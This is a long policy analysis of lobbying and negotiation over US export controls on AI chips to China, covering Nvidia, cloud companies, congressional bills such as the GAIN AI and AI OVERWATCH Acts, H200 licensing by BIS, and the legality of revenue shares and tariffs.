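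The industry therefore seems to have lost the larger argument, at least for now, but it may have won some of the details. Legislators had doubled the original deadline and widened the choice of methods well before the scandal, and the final version could let the Commerce Department decide how strict the checks are. A company that failed to stop the bill could still lobby the department to choose annual certifications over signals, and that decision would attract far less attention than a Senate hearing.

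### What the lobbying figures cover

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million by the SIA, where he is a longtime board member. The effort aimed to persuade federal lawmakers to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. CBS News' sources said Teter spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Teter also oversees Nvidia's legal compliance, according to AFP's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026).

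His role at the SIA makes it harder to treat the association's doubts about feasibility as entirely separate from Nvidia, but it doesn't show that he wrote or approved them. The $10.5 million is the association's figure, not Nvidia's, and other chipmakers that sell to China had their own reasons to support the effort.

Senator Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. He meant the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip measure that Congress left out of the previous year's defence bill, so his figure is weak evidence of Nvidia's lobbying on the Chip Security Act. Adding it to the association's figure could also count some money twice, since Nvidia's membership dues may have paid for part of the association's lobbying.

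Disclosure filings don't show how much either organisation spent against any one bill. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies and associations report their total lobbying spending each quarter. They list the bills and issues they worked on and the chambers and agencies they contacted, but they don't divide the spending among them. An SIA filing that mentions the Chip Security Act may also cover tax credits, tariffs and research funding. It shows that the association lobbied on the bill, but not which changes it asked for.

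The filings also leave out some of the ways a chip company can influence a rule. Under the law, lobbying contacts don't include public testimony, comments in a public rulemaking, or written answers to an official's request for specific information. And when a company meets senators privately, a filing might record that it contacted the Senate that quarter, but not what it told them. Huang held such a meeting with members of the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025 to argue against a provision restricting Nvidia's sales to China, The National (2025) reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that he should testify publicly and under oath instead.

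Supporters of the bill also lobby. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed all three chip measures in Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ran its own campaign. But the companies can afford to keep lobbying for much longer. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China. At that rate, those sales would match the SIA's entire $10.5 million in less than ten hours.

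## When do chipmakers and cloud companies lobby against each other?

In 2025, Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, reportedly supported a bill that would have made Nvidia serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Both companies could outspend the chip industry in Washington, which few advocacy groups could do. Disagreements like this might protect a regulator from capture when it deals with only a few firms, because each side has the money and engineers to supply facts that the other leaves out.

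If officials want to know how long American customers wait for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia has a reason to show them its delivery records when the wait is short, and Microsoft has a reason to show them its unfilled orders when the wait is long. The officials can get the answer without understanding chip supply, as long as they can recognise a genuine record. But if they ask how much computing power Chinese firms rent in Malaysia, the company that sold the chips and the company that rents them out might both prefer that nobody measure it.

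### American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to fill all outstanding American orders before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It would also have barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The Senate passed the Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20. The Act was in a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators supported the Act itself.

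For example, Nvidia might be able to make 100,000 chips of one type in a quarter, while American customers order 90,000 and Chinese customers order 30,000. Without the Act, Nvidia could send all 30,000 to China and leave the Americans 20,000 short. Under the Act, it would have to fill the American orders first, which would leave 10,000 for China. If American orders rose to 100,000, China would get none, so in a long shortage the Act would effectively ban sales to China.

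Nvidia would sell 100,000 chips with or without the Act, but under the Act it would lose the freedom to choose its customers. That freedom is valuable if Chinese buyers would pay more or might otherwise switch to Huawei for good. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported the company's argument that the Act would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because Nvidia would not deprive American customers. If Nvidia was right that Americans weren't waiting for chips, the Act would seldom have blocked a sale, and its main burden would have been paperwork and delay.

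Under the Act, American cloud companies stood to get more chips during a shortage and face less competition from Chinese clouds. Microsoft supported it publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staffers that they supported it too, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, also backed it. Google and Meta took no position. Reuters could not verify the Wall Street Journal's account, but Transport Topics also listed Microsoft and Amazon as supporters.

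The supporters also liked a clause that would have made it easier for cloud companies to expand abroad. It would have let "trusted entities" export chips without government licences, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon were therefore asking for tighter rules on Nvidia's sales to China while seeking looser rules for their own shipments elsewhere.

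Some critics of the Act did not sell chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that it would restrict even chips that posed no threat to national security. According to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, some government officials wondered whether the Act was needed, since the Commerce Department could already enforce export controls.

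ITI, a trade association whose 80 members include both chip and cloud companies, warned congressional leaders in a September 2025 letter that the Act would complicate licensing and strain BIS's limited staff (ITI, 2025). ITI claimed to be giving its members' collective opinion, but Microsoft, a member, was publicly backing the Act by November. An official who relied on the letter would have missed an important disagreement.

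Microsoft and Amazon could check Nvidia's claim about American customers against their own orders. But Amazon made its case in private, so outsiders couldn't check what it told the staffers and Nvidia couldn't respond. Amazon may have had good reason not to disagree publicly with a supplier it depended on.

Lawmakers left the Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. Transport Topics called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at the Capitol on 3 December as the news came out. The White House may have mattered more. President Trump had reportedly taken no position in mid-November, but Trivium China's *White House pushes back on chip legislation* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report of 20 November that the White House was lobbying against the Act. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, already favoured selling chips to China. The House's version of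 the defence bill also had no comparable provision, so opponents only had to keep House negotiators from agreeing to add one.

The Act therefore failed despite the support of two of the world's richest companies, though part of the idea survived. Banks's office later wrote that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales incorporated the Act's core principles (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The rule's 50% cap does tie Chinese sales to American ones.

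### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed giving Congress 30 days' notice of licences for H200-class chips and banning sales to China of anything more powerful, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it. The version his committee passed in January 2026 allowed no exceptions to the ban, as Khawam explains.

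The bill is meant to prevent another H20, the chip Nvidia made for China with performance just under the threshold. Commerce would also have to refuse any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the H200-class performance thresholds, so a new chip could not escape the ban by being slightly slower. The bill would cancel existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China.

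The bill's restrictions would fall mainly on Nvidia and AMD, while large cloud companies would receive most of the relief. A "Trusted United States Person", such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle, could send chips to most other countries without some of the usual licences if it kept ownership and control of the chips and met security standards.

A few days before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on social media in very similar language, and two of them made the same typing error. The publication Model Republic found that several had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns, but it did not identify who had paid for this one. Mast blamed Nvidia. Huang had publicly opposed the bill, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the posts, and the similar wording is not enough to identify who was behind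 them.

Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls on China, endorsed it. The group's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists faster exports to allies for trusted American companies among the bill's main purposes.

In July, senators put a version into their defence bill for fiscal 2027. It required Commerce, before licensing the less advanced AI chips for China, to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or use up factory capacity that American orders need, would not break existing controls on users and uses, and would not help unauthorised parties reach the chips remotely.

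The supply certification has the same aim as the GAIN AI Act, but it has Commerce vouch for American supply. The department would still need supply figures from Nvidia and AMD. American customers could again help check those figures if they were willing to show officials their unfilled orders.

The July version also extended the ban on the most powerful chips for only 18 months, while the House committee's version had no end date. Senator Jim Banks's office did not include faster exports for trusted companies in its list of key provisions.

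In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were both pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the Act removed from the defence bill or softened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), which relays reporting by Politico. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development and that American companies would lose a large market. The two companies compete for the same customers, but the Act's ban would hit both, so neither had a reason to give officials evidence against the other's case.

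Their argument has some support. The research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from roughly 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about half. But the US government loosened its rule on the H200 during that period, and the Chinese government still steered orders to Chinese suppliers. A looser rule on Blackwell chips might not win those customers back.

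The lobbying appears to have failed, since congressional leaders had agreed by early December to put the Act into the final defence bill. Nvidia had less to lose by then. Faisal reports that the company had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors not to expect any revenue from China.

### Rules on renting out chips

The cloud companies are less keen on regulation that applies to their own customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would also have required them to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump repealed in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

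By May 2026, the US government had still taken few steps to control Chinese companies' rental of computing power, according to Tan's (2026) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech, for example, was legally using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing by the think tank IAPS, estimates that renting could increase the computing power available to China by at least 60% in 2026.

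BIS has held since 2009 that providing cloud services is not an export, so it would need the Remote Access Security Act before it could require licences for rentals. If it used that power, cloud companies would have to find out who their customers were and who would actually use the chips. They would risk civil and criminal penalties if they served anyone without a required licence.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

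Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which items, users and uses to cover, according to the law firm Freshfields. The rule could be very broad or narrow, so the cloud companies would get a second chance to influence the outcome. BIS could also write the rule without inviting public comments.

ITI told Congress that the bill could harm the competitiveness of American companies. At a minimum, it wanted legislators to define the bill's targets more precisely, and it said a version by Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden was an improvement. The request for precision was reasonable, and IAPS, which favours the bill, also wanted it to cover the relevant cloud services without reaching low-risk software. Tan expects cloud companies to bear most of the burden of vetting users, because BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

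Much of the lobbying was less visible than ITI's letter. Between September 2024 and September 2025, lawmakers tried and failed four times to close the rental gap. More than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and their associations tried to influence the proposals, according to *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China*, an Associated Press investigation carried by Broadband Breakfast. Wyden blamed the lack of progress largely on the companies' "big wallet". But the disclosure reports behind the investigation don't show how much the lobbying contributed to any of the four failures.

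The government also has its own reasons to tolerate renting. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, so rentals may let Washington see what Chinese developers are doing. Beijing might also retaliate against a ban, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after Washington extended its controls to more Chinese subsidiaries. Tan also points out that BIS could already have attached conditions on remote access to export licences for chips bound for foreign data centres, but did not do so under Biden or Trump. The failure of the bills therefore can't fully explain why renting is still allowed.

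Chipmakers are unlikely to challenge the cloud companies on this issue. Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology, and chipmakers can sell to a data centre in Malaysia even if its tenants are Chinese. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Tan expects Chinese customers to use much of the region's new capacity, under contracts lasting five to seven years.

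Legislators and advocacy groups have had to make the opposing case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (February 2026) urged senators to prioritize the bill. Such groups can argue about the law and collect press reports, but they can't see a cloud company's customer list. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run on their machines, though they technically could.

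The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This could help a company that wants to report a customer but worries about confidentiality, though it would do little to make a company report a customer it wants to keep.

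By December, remote access had become harder for Congress to ignore. Tim Scott opened Huang's Senate hearing by calling reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "unacceptable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Faisal reports that the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act agreed for the defence bill also targets such access, in language McCormick supported. If it becomes law, the cloud companies will have lost at least part of this fight without any large rival lobbying against them.

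### Where rivalry stops helping

Companies check each other's claims only when their interests conflict. Microsoft knows how long it has waited for chips and may gain by saying so, so it is a useful source on Nvidia's deliveries. Nvidia has no similar reason to oppose licence exemptions for Microsoft's foreign data centres, because it sells more chips when Microsoft builds faster. Smaller cloud companies that can't meet the standards for an exemption might object, but they have far less money for lobbying.

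An exemption for cloud companies could also undermine a bill meant to keep computing power from China. The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have made it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to place chips in countries such as Malaysia. The Associated Press found that Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips can train models on Amazon's and Microsoft's overseas clouds. Without effective limits on remote access, the exemption might let Chinese firms rent more computing power.

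Officials can also hear from both sides and still miss the public interest. Nvidia and Microsoft disagreed about who should get scarce chips first. But export controls are supposed to keep dangerous technology from China's military, and American demand is a poor guide to which chips are dangerous. A priority rule for American buyers would hold back a harmless chip that they wanted but wouldn't stop a powerful one that they didn't, so BIS would still need to refuse the licence on security grounds. Neither company would be much help in judging how much the United States learns by letting Chinese developers use American clouds.

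The split between chip sellers and chip buyers may not last. Google took no position on the GAIN AI Act and has since begun selling its own AI chips to outside customers. Amazon also designs AI chips. A cloud company that wanted to sell its own chips to China would need the same export licences as Nvidia, so it would have less reason to tell BIS that Nvidia was asking for too much.

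## How are export licences and revenue shares negotiated?

The Trump administration settled the terms of Nvidia's sales to China mostly in private, in talks between the president, a few Commerce Department officials and the company, whereas the chip bills left a public record of amendments, letters and votes. Much of what outsiders know about those talks comes from two interviews that House committees held under oath in December 2026. They interviewed Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive after his resignation in November, on 1 December and Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, on 2 December.

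Huang and Teter were describing an administration whose permission Nvidia still needed, and White House lawyers had written to both men's legal teams before the interviews. Huang's lawyer told the committees that the White House had not instructed them to withhold anything. Teter knew about a letter but said he hadn't read it. Huang's memory was a bigger obstacle, as he answered "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The interviews are fairly good evidence of what Nvidia offered and paid, but weaker evidence of why the president agreed.

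### The H20 and a payment that never came

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was still below the published threshold. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for stock and supply contracts it could no longer use, because few customers outside China wanted a chip it had deliberately slowed down. Huang told journalists in May that the write-off was "as big as many semiconductor companies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*.

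Officials had therefore cost Nvidia billions of dollars without publishing a rule. A government that can do this to a firm is not obviously under the firm's control.

The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it set its price at 15% of Nvidia's revenue from selling the H20 in China and 15% of AMD's from selling the MI308 there. News reports described this as a deal, and Cameron (2026) still writes in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that the two companies agreed to it.

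But Nvidia never paid the 15%. Teter testified that the administration had expressed an "intent or expectation" of receiving it, and that he had pointed out that no regulation or statute supported this. Of the H20s that Nvidia did ship, "which wasn't very much", he said "we didn't pay any 15 percent" (Gooding, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). His testimony covers only Nvidia, so it doesn't show whether AMD paid.

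Nvidia seems to have refused to pay without being punished, which suggests it had some leverage too. The sum at stake was small, though, because Nvidia shipped so few H20s. If sales had run into the billions, officials might have pressed harder for the money or stopped issuing licences.

### From 50% to 25%

The next negotiation was about the H200, a much more powerful chip that came out in 2023 and is one generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell line. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), Teter said that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200 because he believed it could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China. Huang met President Trump on 3 December (Evans, 2026; Fortune, 2025), and on 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip (Evans, 2026).

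Huang told the House committees that Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds. Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15%. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," he said. Asked whether Nvidia could have accepted 50%, he said making a profit would have been very difficult, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

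Teter remembered it a little differently, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). He described Trump "casting around", asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%. In his account, Huang's role was to explain the commercial consequences, and he told Trump that 25% would make the sales unviable.

Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different parts of the conversation. In Huang's version he was haggling, while in Teter's he was closer to an expert answering questions. In either case, the president was asking Nvidia how much it could afford to pay. Huang then accepted the rate he had reportedly called unviable, so his warning may have been a bargaining position. He may also have been right that large sales at 25% would have made little money, but sales never became large enough to test this.

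The highest share Nvidia could accept depends on what else it could do with the chip. Call the Chinese price P and the least that Nvidia needs to receive for the sale to be worthwhile V. If the government takes a share s, Nvidia keeps (1 − s)P, so it should sell as long as

s ≤ 1 − V/P.

Suppose a chip sells for $100 in China and costs $40 to make. If Nvidia has already made the chip and has no other buyer, V is close to zero and Nvidia gains from a sale at almost any share below 100%. If Nvidia hasn't made it yet, V is $40 and the limit is 60%. If an American customer would pay $90 for the same chip, V is $90 and the limit is 10%.

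In the summer of 2025 Nvidia's H20s had few if any buyers outside China, so the government could have asked for a lot more than 15% of the revenue. H200s do have buyers elsewhere, and in a shortage even 15% might be too much unless Chinese customers paid extra. To judge whether 25% is reasonable, an official therefore needs to know Nvidia's costs, its stock and its other orders. Nvidia has the best figures on these, but it also has an obvious reason to understate the share it could afford.

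The timing is the best evidence that Huang influenced the decision itself. Trump approved the chip five days after seeing him, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said the approval followed intense lobbying by Huang. That meets the requirement that the firm acted before the announcement, but it doesn't establish that Trump would otherwise have refused. The White House had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act two weeks before the meeting, and David Sacks, its AI adviser, already favoured selling American chips to China. Huang may have won a better price and an earlier date for a sale the White House was already inclined to allow.

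### Negotiating the conditions

Trump's announcement settled which chip Nvidia could sell and roughly what it would pay. BIS then published the January 2026 rule, which set a shipment cap and required certifications. Individual licences carry further conditions, which Nvidia helped BIS write.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, wanted one set of terms for all the H200 licences. Teter testified that he helped negotiate them at Kessler's request. He showed a draft to ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese customers to find out which terms they could meet. He combined their objections and suggested changes and passed them on to American officials. According to Evans, Teter also joined a call with several US agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

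BIS has decent reasons to ask firms whether licence conditions are feasible. A condition that no buyer will sign blocks the sale just as a refusal would, and the president had just decided to allow sales. It would also be useful for BIS to know if a particular check was impossible under Chinese law or too vague to follow. Regulators often consult firms about feasibility.

Unusually, Nvidia, the seller, carried the messages between BIS and the Chinese companies. Nvidia earns nothing if the talks fail, so it has little reason to tell BIS that Tencent complained about a condition but would have signed it. BIS could have sent the draft to the Chinese companies itself, or asked AMD to make separate enquiries and compared the answers.

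Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, raised a report that Nvidia had wanted some of the customer checks to apply only when a purchase reached $1 billion. That would buy about 29,000 H100 chips at their release price of $34,000. Teter didn't remember what figure the licences ended up with. He warned that cloud companies might refuse to sign if they had to vet their smaller users more closely.

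The chairmen of the two House committees complained that Nvidia had been helping Chinese companies "negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips". This is close to information capture, since BIS depended on an interested firm to find out what was possible. Comparing the first draft with the final licences would show how much BIS gave up and whether it had good reasons. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires the industry to do the steering, so it fits less clearly here, because Kessler invited Nvidia in and handed over part of the job.

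### What BIS approved and what reached China

On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence records that BIS must keep confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) described the release as the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

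Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to companies in China or with Chinese parents. As of 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report. Nearly 580,000 of these were H200s, which leaves about 300,000 AMD MI325Xs.

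BIS therefore approved roughly 26% of what the companies asked for. That percentage is an unreliable measure of strictness, because a company that expects BIS to cut its request can ask for more. The cap may also explain most of the reduction. Khawam estimated that the January rule would allow exports of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, and the approvals add up to slightly less than that. The match may be a coincidence, since the cap applies to each chip model separately. If it isn't, the 26% reflects a limit on the total rather than a decision by reviewers to turn down three-quarters of the chips on security grounds.

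Four of the buyers attracted most of the criticism:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

The four buyers together account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military, and the stated purpose of the controls is to keep advanced chips away from that military. But the department added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Being on the list also doesn't by itself bar a company from buying American chips. A fair criticism of BIS would have to show that it knew about a buyer's military work when it approved the licence, or could easily have found out.

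Mast's committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. "Possible" is an important qualifier, and when a licence request names a dubious intermediary, BIS can at least see it and refuse the request.

Very few of the approved chips reached China. The published entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been "very few shipments" and that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*), even though BIS had by then approved around ten Chinese firms as buyers.

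China's government was responsible for much of the gap. It first blocked H200 imports, then let in small quantities. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing was issuing its own import licences, under which ByteDance and Tencent had received limited deliveries. Both companies had to keep most of their permitted purchases outside the mainland. Nvidia reported that month that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and it wrote down $400 million of excess H200 stock. In November it said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding approvals.

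Judging by deliveries, the policy had not helped Chinese AI developers much by November 2026. Approvals are the better measure of whether BIS has been lenient, because BIS could not count on Beijing to block the chips when it made those decisions.

### Did Kessler rush the approvals?

The Information's report on the licensing process was circulating the day before Mast's release made headlines. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, it said that Kessler had in recent months pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China. Two of them said that he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

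The closest thing to a reply came from a BIS spokesperson on 20 November, in response to the committee's release. The spokesperson said that BIS based its H200 licensing on the January rule, which imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, and that it had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about approvals and rejections. The spokesperson defended the standard but didn't address the claim that Kessler pressed staff to apply it quickly.

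Nvidia said that the review and licensing process for the H200 had taken more than half a year, with strict conditions and limited volumes. The ordinary process should take no more than 90 days, so the licences were slow by that measure. This seems to conflict with the account that they were rushed, but both might be true, for example if the departments argued for months and Kessler then lost patience.

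EconoTimes reports that the licence approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, but BIS didn't publish the new rule until January. If BIS approved some H200 licences in December, it did so while its published standard was still a presumption of denial. That standard allowed exceptions, and the president had just announced one, but the decision would still have come before the general rule.

Kessler wouldn't necessarily have broken any rule by overriding another department. When the reviewing departments disagree, a Commerce official who chairs the interagency committee makes the first decision, and the other departments can appeal as far as the president. It would be more serious if staff issued licences before the Defense Department could appeal, or if objectors stopped appealing because they knew what the president wanted.

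Kessler may also have hurried approvals for reasons unrelated to Nvidia. Trump had publicly approved the exports, and Kessler may have seen it as his job to carry out the president's policy. But even with that general approval, "case-by-case review" requires somebody to look at each buyer and sometimes refuse. If staff felt they had to approve, the review would have lost much of its value while the text of the rule stayed the same. This matches Carpenter and Moss's description of corrosive capture, except that the reported pressure came from the head of the agency. It would be evidence of capture only if Nvidia had asked Kessler to apply that pressure.

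### A fee, an export tax or a tariff?

The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. Teter cited both as reasons for not paying the 15%.

The ban on fees keeps a licensing agency from having a financial reason to approve more licences. The export clause is older and broader, and a payment can violate it whatever the government calls it. The 15% share of chip revenue would be hard to defend as a charge for a service, like a passport fee. In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo because the tax was based on the cargo's value, which was a poor measure of how much a shipper used the port. Revenue is a similarly poor measure of BIS's work, since a chip that sells for $34,000 takes no more work to review than one that sells for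 $10,000.

The companies might also have made the payments voluntarily, as a kind of contract, but a payment is hard to call voluntary when the government has banned the sale and offers to lift the ban in return.

For the H200, the administration used a different legal form, a 25% import tariff that Trump imposed on certain advanced chips in January 2026. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and the January export rule required an independent US laboratory to test them before they went on to China. Each chip therefore has to enter the United States first, where the government can collect the tariff.

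The tariff has a much stronger legal basis than the 15% expectation. Import duties are constitutional, and Congress has given the president power to impose them on national security grounds. Customs officers also collect them at the border, so Nvidia can't decline to pay as it did with the H20. It's less clear that a court would accept this particular tariff. A chip that stops in the United States for a test on its way from Taiwan to China looks a lot like an export, and the tariff raises the same share of revenue that Trump and Huang had negotiated as the price of the licence. According to BigGo Finance, Huang himself described the 25% as a licensing fee. He may have been speaking loosely, but a challenger would use that description in court.

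It isn't obvious who would challenge the tariff in court. Nvidia and AMD pay it, so they have the clearest right to sue, but they also need the licences, and if they won, the administration might stop approving sales. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would comply with such a charge if the government enacted it properly and applied it to the whole industry. If the rule bound several hundred exporters, at least one would probably have so little business in China that it would be willing to sue. With only two, an unlawful charge could last for years because both would rather keep selling than sue.

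### What the government stood to earn

The sums could have been large for a licensing system. The H200's actual price to Chinese buyers depends on the deal, but the H100, from the same generation, cost $34,000 at its release. At that price, the approved H200s would bring in

580,000 × $34,000 × 25% ≈ $4.9 billion.

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025, and the tariff on these chips could have raised around 26 times that amount. At $8,500 per chip, the tariff on about 22,500 chips, or 4% of the number approved, would cover the agency's budget for the year. Actual revenue could be much lower, because older chips may sell for less and customs officers apply the tariff to the value the importer declares. At half the price, the total would still be about $2.5 billion.

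This money goes to the Treasury, not BIS, so a licensing officer gains nothing by approving another 10,000 chips. The White House can overrule BIS and has more incentive to approve sales. According to Teter, it wanted more money for the Treasury from H200 sales.

The federal government takes in more than $5 trillion a year, so $4.9 billion is less than a thousandth of its revenue and unlikely to persuade officials to give up a security policy they believe in. But a president can announce $4.9 billion as a win, while the benefit of denying a chip to a Chinese laboratory is hard to see and impossible to put in a budget. The revenue would also grow each time the government loosened the rule, for example by raising the cap or allowing more expensive Blackwell chips. A later official who wanted to tighten controls would then have to explain how to replace the money.

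Critics in Congress made this objection as soon as the administration announced the 15% share. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either," said Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee. After Huang's testimony, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of having "put U.S. national security up for sale".

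### The administration's defence

Officials answered that the controls were still in place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of Nvidia's older chips to China needed no further limits. He noted that the administration had acted that week to block China's remote access to the latest chips. On this view, the H200 policy was a limited concession. The chip was a generation old, the government capped the quantity, buyers had to accept conditions, American taxpayers got a share, and Blackwell chips remained off limits. Nvidia would earn money that might otherwise go to Huawei, and Chinese developers would keep using American technology.

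This is roughly what Peltzman's model predicts from an official who wants support from both an industry and its opponents. It's also a coherent policy that someone with no ties to Huang could defend. Its weak point is the revenue share. If selling H200s to China helps American security by weakening Huawei, a 25% charge works against that by making the H200 more expensive or less profitable. If the sales are dangerous, the charge doesn't make them safer. It could be justified as a way to discourage excess sales, but the cap already limits those. The most natural reading is that the government wanted the money, which is a normal aim but a poor basis for deciding which chips China should have.

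The administration was also more divided than its defence suggests. Bessent said he was frustrated that the Commerce Department had taken so long to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US is investigating over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Commerce had been the more accommodating department, but it was losing the argument in November.

### Who has the upper hand?

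Huang told the committees that the opportunity to compete in China was "a big gift for us". He estimated the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year, and said the company would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of Blackwell sales as well. His remarks show that Nvidia is not dictating terms to its regulator. The government can stop sales with a letter, and in under a year it has raised the share it demands from nothing to 25%. Nvidia says it had never before paid the government a share of its revenue.

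Nvidia also has some bargaining power, because it makes most of its money outside China and can walk away, as it did in November. Officials who want American AI to dominate world markets need Nvidia to prosper, and they rely on the company for much of their information about its chips, costs and customers. Beijing can cancel any deal between Nvidia and the officials by refusing imports, as it did for most of 2026.

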